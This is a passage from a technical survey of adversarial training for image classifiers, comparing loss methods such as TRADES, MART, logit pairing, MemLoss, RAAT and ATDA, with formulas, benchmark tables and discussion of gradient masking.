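Robust overfitting suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for adversarial training. Adding more images helps, even if their only labels are pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 such images, the best robust accuracy of their 18-layer network rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. This was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping alone, but they still had to choose a good checkpoint because accuracy varied widely between the last epochs.

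Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then generate new images from pure noise, are another source of training images. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues trained robust networks on up to 50 million generated images, a method that Huang and colleagues call DM-AT. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the method needs no additional photographs.

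The table combines results from RobustBench and from Huang and colleagues. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer. The training recipes differ between rows, so small differences in results mean little.

| Network | Added images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 57.20 |
| WRN-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | 91.10 | 65.88 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million synthetic | 91.12 | 63.35 |
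| WRN-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million synthetic | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Training WRN-70-16 on additional photographs raised its robust accuracy by 8.7 points and its clean accuracy by 5.8 points. Few other changes improve both by so much. Extra images can also make up for a smaller network. An 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 58.63% robust accuracy, more than the much larger WRN-70-16 reached without extra images.

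The increase from 1 million to 20 million images came with six times as many epochs. Longer training probably explains little of the gain, because doubling the epochs with 1 million images added only 0.6 points.

The quality of generated images matters as well as their number. A 2021 method trained WRN-28-10 on 100 million generated images and reached 63.44%, while DM-AT came within 0.1 points using 1 million images from a better generator.

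Extra data may also remove most of the gain from a new loss term. Huang and colleagues added a loss that pulls the classifier's features for an adversarial image towards the features that a diffusion model computes for the original image. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 points with only the original 50,000 training images, 0.7 with 1 million synthetic images added and 0.6 with 20 million. In their comparison, IKL, a modified KL loss from 2024, gained 1.9 points without synthetic images and 0.4 with 20 million.

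### Scaling data and model size

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness depends on network size and the amount and quality of training data. They trained eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match. Their generators had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

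They then fitted a formula for the test loss, which mixes clean and adversarial performance:

L = A / Nᵖ + B(1 + FID)^q / Dʳ + E(1 + FID)^s

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the fit determines the constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third term remains no matter how large both become, but better images reduce it.

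The results also show how to divide extra computation between network size and dataset size. With good synthetic images, the best use of ten times as much computation is a network about 3.6 times as large and a dataset about 2.7 times as large. With the worst images, the best factors are about 5.4 and 1.9, since more poor images add little. Earlier record networks were far from the best balance. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation, then raised it by three points with a larger computing budget.

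The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates so far, and it assumes today's architectures and training methods.

In a small test that gave a similar limit, people agreed with the original label on only about 90% of images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. The attack had changed what the other images seemed to show, so that a horse, for example, no longer looked like one. If that estimate is right, a classifier that labels images as people do would also score about 90% on this benchmark, and a higher score would not mean better vision.

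### The best current results

The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is WRN-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues. Adding MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in the features, to the trained network raises its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack that approximates the gradient of this operation reduces accuracy to 73.10%, so the apparent improvement came from gradient masking.

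RobustBench no longer fully covers recent work. The newest model it listed in July 2026 dated from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). Among newer results, Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% robust accuracy with ViT-B/2, 50 million synthetic images and their added loss. This is 1.7 points below RobustBench's top entry, but they used a sixth as many synthetic images and reached higher clean accuracy (95.13% against 93.68%).

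On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack that Bunzel lists is 62.12%, for a large Swin transformer with MeanSparse. This figure may be too high, because adapted attacks lowered the accuracy of two MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 and 3.1 points.

Robust ImageNet networks are often trained from existing networks. Huang and colleagues spent 100 epochs adversarially training networks that had already learned general image features without labels. They used TRADES with only three attack steps because ImageNet training takes so much computation. Adding 4 million synthetic images raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, from 49.40% to 54.34%, and their added loss brought it to 56.42%. Singh, Croce and Hein found that replacing the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers improved robustness to types of perturbation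 that training had not included.

All these networks still lose clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### The 2017 recipe and its successors

Two training recipes are now common on CIFAR-10. Papers that propose a new loss usually train on the original images only, so that extra data does not affect the comparison. For example, Wang, Ye and colleagues based their 2026 experiments on the settings of Pang and colleagues. The second recipe, used for record results, relies on synthetic images. Huang and colleagues trained their wide residual networks with the same attack, TRADES weight, weight decay and averaging as the top RobustBench entry.

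The table compares both with the original. β is the weight of the KL term in TRADES.

| Setting | 2017 | Original images only, 2020 | Top of RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-34-10 | WRN-34-10 | WRN-94-16 |
| Added images | None | None | 300 million synthetic |
| Loss | Cross-entropy on attacked images | Cross-entropy on attacked images | TRADES, β = 5 |
| Attack steps | 7 of 2/255 | 10 of 2/255 | 10 of 2/255 |
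| Optimiser | SGD, momentum | SGD, momentum | SGD, Nesterov momentum |
| Initial or peak learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Schedule | Cuts at epochs 100 and 150 of 200 | Cuts at epochs 100 and 105 of 110 | Smooth (cosine) |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Label smoothing | None | None | 0.1 |
| Network kept | Last | Best under PGD | Averaged weights |
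| Clean accuracy (%) | 87.14 | 86.07 | 93.68 |
| AutoAttack accuracy (%) | 44.04 | 52.19 | 73.71 |

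## Loss terms added to PGD adversarial training

Many later methods keep the projected gradient steps of PGD-AT but add terms to the training loss, and some also change what the attack maximises. Most try to recover clean accuracy lost under PGD-AT, or to gain more robustness for the accuracy lost.

In the formulas, x is a clean image, x′ is its adversarial copy, f(x) is the list of class probabilities for x, y is the correct label and CE is the cross-entropy.

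### Training on clean and adversarial images

The simplest change is to train on both versions of each image:

w · CE(f(x), y) + (1 − w) · CE(f(x′), y)

The attack still maximises CE(f(x′), y), and w = 0 gives PGD-AT. The first term rewards accuracy on unmodified images, which PGD-AT never trains on. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) weighted both terms equally in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* and found that this worked better for them than the pure min-max objective.

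*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko et al., 2018) compared the mixed loss with purely adversarial training on 1,000 test images per dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the mixed loss raised clean accuracy from 41.2% to 46.3% but lowered robust accuracy from 16.3% to 9.4%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by eight points without lowering robust accuracy. However, both CIFAR-10 networks had only about 7% robust accuracy, because they were small and ε was 16/255, twice the usual radius.

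### Adversarial logit pairing

Cross-entropy teaches the network that x and x′ belong to the same class, but not that x′ is closer to x than to any other member of that class. Adversarial logit pairing adds this information by penalising the distance between the two lists of logits, z(x) and z(x′):

CE(f(x), y) + CE(f(x′), y) + λ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

The attack maximises cross-entropy, as before. With this loss, Kannan and colleagues raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, compared with the mixed loss alone. The largest gain was on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 27.9%. The ImageNet attacks were targeted, which makes them easier to resist because they must produce one particular wrong class. They were also short, with at most ten steps of 2/255, or 1.25 times the radius in total.

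Longer attacks removed the robustness gain from adversarial logit pairing within months. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Targeted attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Attacks needed more steps on this network than on an ordinary one, but reduced the accuracy of both to almost zero. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than the ordinary network's, which slows gradient attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

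Evaluating the released network did not fully test the method, because its training applied the label loss only to clean images. Kannan and colleagues also told Engstrom's team that the published figures came from other, unreleased networks. Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained the recommended version themselves and attacked it with large steps and many restarts. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

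| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial images | 88.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Clean and adversarial images, with pairing | 89.9 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial images only | 88.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Adversarial images only, with pairing | 85.7 | 6.4 | 16.5 |

Pairing improved results by two to four points when half of each batch was clean, but it did not improve PGD-AT. This may be because the pairing term makes up for the lower weight that the mixed loss gives to adversarial images. On Tiny ImageNet, plain PGD-AT was more robust than the mixed loss with pairing.

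Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two random clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both gave high PGD accuracy on MNIST, but both turned out to mask gradients. The network that Mosbach and colleagues trained with logit squeezing had 70.6% accuracy under 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. Using 200 steps of about 0.2 reduced this to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts reduced it to 5.0%. Accuracy was still 54.1% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, so a failed SPSA attack does not rule out gradient masking.

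*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that adversarial logit pairing works partly by limiting the size of the logits. Halving all of a network's logits cuts the pairing penalty to a quarter without moving the decision boundary.

### Clean error and boundary error

TRADES also compares the outputs for x and x′, but *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives the penalty from a bound on the robust error. The derivation starts with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and a score s(x) whose sign is the prediction.

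An attacker can get a wrong answer in two ways. Either the classifier is already wrong on the clean input, or it is right but the decision boundary lies within ε. No input belongs to both groups, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network, for example, has a clean error of 12.86% and, measured with AutoAttack, a boundary error of at least 43.10%. Most of its errors under attack are therefore on images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

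A classifier with lower clean error can have higher robust error. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label switches between two classes every ε. The best classifier on clean inputs follows every switch and has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker who can move the input by up to ε can always reach the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error and a robust error of 50%.

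Wang, Ye and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Yao-Yuan Yang and others, which found that the classes in several common image datasets lie more than 2ε apart. A classifier that is both accurate and robust can exist for such data, so the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the training methods or the limited data.

### The surrogate bound

Both errors count mistakes, and a count gives no useful gradient. Zhang, Xing and colleagues replace it with a smooth surrogate φ, such as the logistic loss φ(a) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is 1 at a = 0 and larger for negative a. Their bound is

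robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess surrogate loss) + E[ max φ(s(x)·s(x′)/λ) ]

R* is the lowest clean error that any classifier could reach. The excess surrogate loss is the classifier's average φ(s(x)·y) minus the lowest possible average, and ψ⁻¹ converts this excess loss into an upper limit on the excess clean error. For the hinge loss, max(1 − a, 0), ψ⁻¹ leaves its input unchanged.

The last term, with its maximum taken over all x′ in the ball, is an upper bound on the boundary error. If an attack can flip the prediction, s(x) and s(x′) have opposite signs, so their product is negative and φ is above 1. If no attack can, φ is at least 0. The average of φ is therefore at least the share of inputs whose prediction an attack can flip. This share is at least as large as the boundary error, which leaves out inputs that the classifier already gets wrong.

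Zhang, Xing and colleagues also prove that no better bound of this form holds for every data distribution. The bound may still be loose on real data, because the proof concerns the worst distribution. They tested the bound on a network trained to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart, and called the gap between the bound and the robust error very small. The gap was about 0.006, but the robust error was also about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

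### The TRADES loss

For many classes, the training objective becomes

CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

where β = 1/λ. This step drops ψ⁻¹ and moves λ outside the surrogate, so the theorem motivates the loss but does not strictly cover it. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images. The second moves the decision boundary away from them by penalising any change in the prediction within the ball.

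The TRADES attack maximises the KL term instead of the cross-entropy, so it searches for the point where the prediction differs most from the clean one, whether or not the clean one is correct. The attack needs no label, which makes TRADES usable on images with only pseudo-labels. It cannot start at the clean image, because the divergence there is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero. TRADES therefore adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before the first step.

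TRADES becomes ordinary training as β approaches zero, and as β grows without limit, its best solution becomes a network that gives the same output for every image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues tested values of β between these extremes on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer residual network and a 20-step PGD attack.

| β | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
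| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As β increases, the model loses steadily more clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, β has little effect on clean accuracy, which falls only from 99.41% to 99.16% over the same range.

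On the larger WRN-34-10, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy with β = 6, and 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy with β = 1. The 2017 PGD-AT network had 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy under the same attack. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the 56.61% only to 56.43%, a much smaller drop than logit pairing showed under stronger attacks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, robust accuracy was nearly the same for TRADES (96.07%) and PGD-AT (96.01%).

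TRADES also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a black-box contest on Tiny ImageNet with about 2,000 submissions. The mean ℓ2 perturbation attackers needed to fool it was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

The comparison with early stopping showed that much of the lead on CIFAR-10 comes from training settings. Pang and colleagues note that even the TRADES code and the improved PGD-AT of Rice and colleagues differ in weight decay, starting noise and batch-normalisation mode.

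### MART

TRADES penalises a changed prediction equally for every image. Its KL term is zero whenever the network gives the same class probabilities for x and x′, even if both predictions are wrong. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked whether images that the network misclassifies even without an attack need different treatment.

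In one experiment, a small convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. The network was then retrained several times, each time with either the misclassified 13% or an equally large set of correctly classified images treated differently.

| Change to one set | Misclassified images | Correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
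| No perturbation | Robustness drops sharply | Slight drop |
| FGSM instead of PGD | Almost no effect | Robustness drops |
| KL term added to the loss | Clear gain | Smaller gain |

The misclassified images thus need some perturbation, but its exact strength matters less than the loss. MART (misclassification aware adversarial training) turns this into the loss

BCE(f(x′), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

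Here p_y(x) is the probability the network assigns to the correct class on the clean image. The factor 1 − p_y(x) is close to 1 for images the network gets badly wrong and close to 0 for images it classifies correctly with high confidence. It changes smoothly, unlike a strict division into right and wrong, so it can be differentiated during training.

BCE, "boosted" cross-entropy, adds a second term to the usual one:

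BCE(f(x′), y) = −ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − max_{k≠y} p_k(x′))

The second term grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. If the correct class has probability 0.6, the term is 0.51 when one wrong class has the remaining 0.4, but 0.22 when two wrong classes have 0.2 each. The term therefore widens the margin where an attack is most likely to succeed.

The attack maximises plain cross-entropy, as in PGD-AT. Wang, Zou and colleagues saw no benefit from maximising the KL divergence instead. The loss does not require a full-strength attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues combined it with friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack early.

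The original results on WRN-34-10 are below. "CW" is PGD applied to a difference between logits instead of the cross-entropy. The columns marked "best" use the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under that attack.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | CW, best | CW, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30 | 52.68 | 49.31 | 50.73 | 48.47 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 53.16 | 51.98 | 51.12 |
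| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 57.39 | 54.58 | 54.53 |

MART's robust accuracy was about two points higher than that of TRADES at the best checkpoint and about four points higher at the last, so MART showed less robust overfitting. Removing either the KL term or the factor 1 − p_y(x) from MART's loss clearly reduced robustness. The KL term helped mainly late in training, by limiting overfitting.

Wang, Zou and colleagues cited a failed SPSA attack as evidence that MART does not mask gradients, but SPSA had also failed to reveal the masking in logit squeezing. Wang, Ye and colleagues compared MART with PGD-AT using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Under ten-step PGD, MART's accuracy was 53.61% and PGD-AT's was 51.81%. Under AutoAttack, the accuracies were 46.70% and 46.74%. MART's clean accuracy was five points lower than PGD-AT's. MART's lead under PGD in the original paper therefore probably overstates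 what MART adds.

### The losses on one example

To see how differently these losses act, suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.6 on the adversarial one.

- PGD-AT uses only the adversarial prediction, so its loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511.
- The equally weighted mixture averages this with −ln 0.8 = 0.223, which gives 0.367.
- The KL divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.0915. With β = 6, TRADES gives 0.223 + 0.549 = 0.772.
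- For MART, the strongest wrong class has probability 0.4, so BCE = −ln 0.6 − ln(1 − 0.4) = 1.022. The KL term, also with β = 6, is 6 × 0.0915 × 0.2 = 0.110, and the total is 1.131.

The totals are on different scales, so a higher total does not mean a stricter method. The table therefore compares the losses by how they change the predictions. Each entry is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's lead, which is its logit minus the other class's logit. Training pushes the lead up where the entry is positive and down where it is negative.

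| Loss | Attack maximises | Push on the clean lead | Push on the adversarial lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Cross-entropy | 0 | +0.40 |
| Mixture, w = ½ | Cross-entropy | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | KL divergence | −0.74 | +1.20 |
| MART, β = 6 | Cross-entropy | −0.10 | +1.04 |

TRADES narrows the gap between the clean and adversarial predictions by moving both. Its cross-entropy term raises the clean lead by 0.20, but its KL term lowers it by 0.94, because a less confident clean prediction is also closer to the adversarial one. With β = 1, the KL term lowers the clean lead by only 0.16, so the lead still grows. This is consistent with the fall in clean accuracy at higher β, although a less confident prediction can still be correct.

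In this example, MART mostly increases the correct class's lead on the adversarial image. It multiplies the KL term's weight of 6 by one minus the correct class's probability on the clean image. That probability is 0.8 here, so the weight falls to 1.2. If the probability were 0.3, the weight would be 4.2. In a real network, the clean and adversarial predictions depend on the same parameters, so changing one also changes the other.

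### MemLoss

Adversarial training usually discards each adversarial example after one update. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) suspected in *MemLoss* that a network forgets earlier examples as it adapts to new ones. They trained a small network on points in a plane and found that, after epoch 116, it misclassified some adversarial examples from epoch 115.

Their method stores the adversarial copy x″ of each image from the previous epoch and adds a term to TRADES:

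CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) + β′ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x″)) · (1 − p_y(x″))

The attack finds x′ by maximising the KL divergence, as in TRADES. The old adversarial copy, x″, needs no new attack. The last factor resembles MART's but depends on x″, so the term gives more weight to old examples that still fool the network. Keeping examples from several epochs took more memory and worked less well than keeping those from one epoch.

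PGD finds only one local maximum per image, and x″ gives training a second point with one extra pass. A perfect attack would make this redundant, because the old example lies in the same ball as the new one and could never have a higher divergence than the true maximum.

Mahdi and colleagues tested 18-layer networks at ε = 8/255 with β = 5 and β′ = 2. They also added the term to HAT, a 2022 method that reduces needlessly wide margins around the decision boundary. The robust accuracy figures are for AutoAttack.

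| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.16 | 45.83 | 54.94 | 21.04 | 92.23 | 41.76 |
| MART | 79.86 | 47.22 | 50.21 | 22.78 | 88.42 | 44.86 |
| TRADES | 82.85 | 48.84 | 54.26 | 21.98 | 90.49 | 49.65 |
| TRADES + MemLoss | 83.08 | 49.79 | 56.81 | 24.24 | 90.10 | 51.58 |
| HAT | 84.35 | 47.41 | 55.99 | 21.74 | 91.79 | 51.13 |
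| HAT + MemLoss | 85.51 | 49.24 | 59.84 | 22.76 | 91.40 | 51.71 |

The added term improved robustness by 0.6 to 2.3 points in all six comparisons. It also improved clean accuracy in the four comparisons on CIFAR. Gradient masking seems unlikely, since raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%.

Some of the comparisons also changed β. At ε = 12/255, MemLoss had clean accuracy three points higher than TRADES, but it used β = 2.5 while TRADES used 6, and a lower β raises clean accuracy by itself. Mahdi and colleagues provide better evidence in a CIFAR-10 plot that varies β for both methods, where MemLoss was more robust than TRADES at similar clean accuracy. They give no spread over repeated runs, and they chose checkpoints by PGD accuracy on the test images, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

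### Robust Alignment

Wang, Ye and colleagues built their 2026 method on the finding, described earlier, that images close to the decision boundary hardly need their full perturbation. They argue that PGD-AT makes the boundary too complicated by forcing the network to treat every perturbed copy as the same thing. As long as the label stays the same, they want the internal features h to change in proportion to the perturbation δ:

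h(x + μδ) − h(x) = μ · (h(x + δ) − h(x)), for μ between 0 and 1

The goal of robust alignment is to make each layer linear along the direction of the attack, much as GradAlign is meant to keep the loss linear within the perturbation ball.

Their training method, RAAT, approaches the goal with two changes to PGD-AT. First, it attacks each image with a tenth of the usual radius. If this weak attack succeeds, training uses the weakly perturbed copy, and otherwise the fully perturbed one. Second, for images that the network classifies correctly, RAAT adds a consistency term. It makes two random variants a and b of the image by cropping and mirroring, attacks both to get a′ and b′, and blends them with a random weight m:

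JS( f(m·a′ + (1 − m)·b′), m·f(a) + (1 − m)·f(b) )

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. The term penalizes differences between the prediction for a blend of two adversarial images and the blend of the predictions for the two clean images. The RAAT++ variant replaces cross-entropy with MART's boosted cross-entropy and adds MART's KL term.

Wang, Ye and colleagues present a theorem that the consistency term acts on derivatives "of all orders", but the sum in it starts at the second order. A function with a steep, constant slope would therefore incur no penalty, although small perturbations would change its output greatly. The theorem also takes the limit as ε goes to zero, where a′ and a coincide. It therefore explains why the term makes the network smoother between variants of an image, but not why the network should resist attacks.

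The first change also seems to conflict with the findings behind MART. If the network already misclassifies an image, it will nearly always misclassify it under the weak attack too, so RAAT trains on that image with almost no perturbation. In Wang, Zou and colleagues' experiment, training on misclassified images this way sharply reduced robustness. They fixed the set of images in advance, whereas RAAT updates its selection during training, which may explain the different results.

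The table gives results for an 18-layer network, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT (2022) adds a simpler consistency term, JS(f(a′), f(b′)), to PGD-AT.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet clean | Tiny ImageNet AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92 | 46.74 | 56.56 | 25.02 | 46.32 | 17.07 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 47.62 | 55.39 | 24.51 | 46.75 | 16.60 |
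| MART | 77.93 | 46.70 | 49.83 | 25.00 | 39.70 | 17.18 |
| Cons-AT | 83.42 | 47.72 | 58.53 | 25.39 | 46.54 | 17.60 |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 58.53 | 25.65 | 46.77 | 17.88 |
| RAAT++ | 79.70 | 47.50 | 53.12 | 25.32 | 41.69 | 17.21 |

RAAT beats PGD-AT on both measures on all three datasets, by 0.6 to 1.2 points under AutoAttack. But Cons-AT achieves most of this improvement, and RAAT's further gain of 0.2 to 0.3 points is about the size of the variation between runs. RAAT also attacks two variants of every image, so it needs at least twice the attack computation of PGD-AT.

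Wang, Ye and colleagues also report how much "the best of RAAT/RAAT++" improves on the best earlier method for each measure. On CIFAR-10, the clean and PGD figures come from different networks. RAAT has the best clean accuracy, while RAAT++ has the best PGD accuracy but is four points less accurate than RAAT on clean images.

In a stronger test, they added their changes to ReBAT, a 2023 method that uses averaged weights. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. RPAT, a 2025 method that encourages predictions to change smoothly with the perturbation, reached 82.27% clean accuracy and 50.75% under AutoAttack. PGD-AT with averaged weights had the highest clean accuracy of the four, 83.50%, but the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, 49.89%.

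The choice of baseline matters as much as these differences. Wang, Ye and colleagues took their training settings from Pang and colleagues, whose 18-layer PGD-AT network reached 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. That is 1.8 points above the PGD-AT result in the table and 0.6 points above RAAT, though RAAT's clean accuracy is 1.2 points higher than that of Pang and colleagues' network.

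## Aligning clean and adversarial examples as two domains

Logit pairing and TRADES compare each image with its own adversarial copy. In 2018, Song and colleagues proposed adversarial training with domain adaptation (ATDA), which compares whole batches instead. It makes the network's outputs for a batch of adversarial images statistically similar to its outputs for the clean batch. Later methods replaced ATDA's fixed statistics with a trained domain classifier, or went back to comparing pairs.

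### The adversarial domain

Song and colleagues call the set of all allowed altered copies the adversarial domain. FGSM samples only a small part of it. PGD finds copies that do more damage but takes longer, and no theory shows that its copies represent the domain well either.

They therefore treat the FGSM copies as a small labelled sample of the target domain. Training estimates the whole domain's statistics from this sample and brings them closer to those of the clean images.

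ATDA compares clean and adversarial examples at the logits. Perturbations that are invisible in the pixels grow from layer to layer, so they make a large difference near the output.

### The ATDA loss

ATDA minimises

CE(f(x), y) + CE(f(x′), y) + λ · (L_mean + L_cov + L_margin), with λ = 1/3

The first two terms train the network on clean and adversarial images with equal weight. The next two are simple forms of MMD and CORAL and need no labels:

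L_mean = ‖μ − μ′‖₁ / n

L_cov = ‖C − C′‖₁ / n²

Here n is the number of classes, μ and C are the mean and covariance matrix of the clean logits in the batch, and μ′ and C′ are those of the adversarial logits. The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of all entries.

L_margin uses the labels. ATDA keeps a centre c_j among the logits for each class j, and penalises an image whose logits z are not clearly closer to the centre of their own class than to the others:

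L_margin = average of ln(1 + exp(‖z − c_y‖₁ − ‖z − c_j‖₁))

The average runs over all clean and adversarial images and, for each image, over all wrong classes j.

One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of clean images.
2. Make an FGSM copy of each, using the loss for the class the network predicts instead of the correct class. This avoids label leaking.
3. Compute the logits of all clean and adversarial images.
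4. Move each class centre up to a tenth of the way towards the average logits of its class in the batch.
5. Compute the full loss and update the weights.

Song and colleagues assume that each domain's logits follow a multivariate normal distribution, which is fully determined by its mean and covariance. But a good classifier's logits form a separate cluster for each class, so they are not normally distributed. The logits of two domains can therefore have the same mean and covariance but different distributions.

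### An example with two images

Suppose there are two classes and one image of each. The clean logits are (2, 0) for the first image and (0, 2) for the second, so the network classifies both correctly. The class centres lie at the same two points. The table gives the loss terms for three possible results of an attack.

| Adversarial logits | L_mean | L_cov | L_margin | Cross-entropy on adversarial images |
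|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2), unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| (0, 2) and (2, 0), swapped | 0 | 0 | 2.02 | 2.13 |

In the second row, the network no longer separates the classes. The means still match at (1, 1), but the covariances differ because the adversarial logits are constant. In the third row, both alignment terms are zero although both predictions are wrong.

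Such swaps can easily happen. With two classes, every successful attack moves an image to the other class, so an attack that fools the network on all images comes close to swapping the classes.

Alignment must therefore be combined with a term that uses the labels. ATDA has two such terms, the adversarial cross-entropy and the margin loss. The margin loss is less dependable here because each centre moves toward both the clean and the adversarial logits of its class. If the swap lasted, both centres would drift to (1, 1). The two distances in the margin loss would then always be equal, and its gradient would be zero.

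### Results with a one-step attack

Song and colleagues compared ATDA with training on the same clean and FGSM images without the added loss terms. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | ε | Clean, no alignment | Clean, ATDA | PGD, no alignment | PGD, ATDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 90.9 | 85.5 | 7.4 | 68.6 |
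| SVHN | 0.02 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 44.4 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 49.5 | 58.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 18.0 | 26.2 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the baseline without alignment had 88.8% accuracy under FGSM and 7.4% under PGD, which looks like catastrophic overfitting. ATDA prevented it. On the other datasets, the baseline's accuracy under PGD was within eight points of its accuracy under FGSM, so ATDA's gains of eight to nine points there probably have another cause.

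ATDA aligned the clean and adversarial domains as intended. On Fashion-MNIST, the MMD between clean and FGSM logits fell from 5.353 without alignment to 0.005 with ATDA. For PGD examples, which ATDA had not used in training, the MMD fell from 2.909 to 0.019.

Smaller logits could explain part of this. Halving all logits halves L_mean and reduces L_cov to a quarter without changing any prediction. The same objection applies to logit pairing. Logit squeezing, which penalises large logits directly, masked gradients. In ATDA, the two cross-entropy terms counteract this shrinkage, but Song and colleagues do not report how large the logits were.

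They also tested the added terms separately, averaging accuracy over several attacks. The mean and covariance terms accounted for most of the improvement. The margin loss usually helped too, but less consistently across datasets, and the full method was only slightly more accurate than the version without it. This small gain fits the two-image example, since the adversarial cross-entropy already penalises a swap.

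### PATDA, the version with PGD

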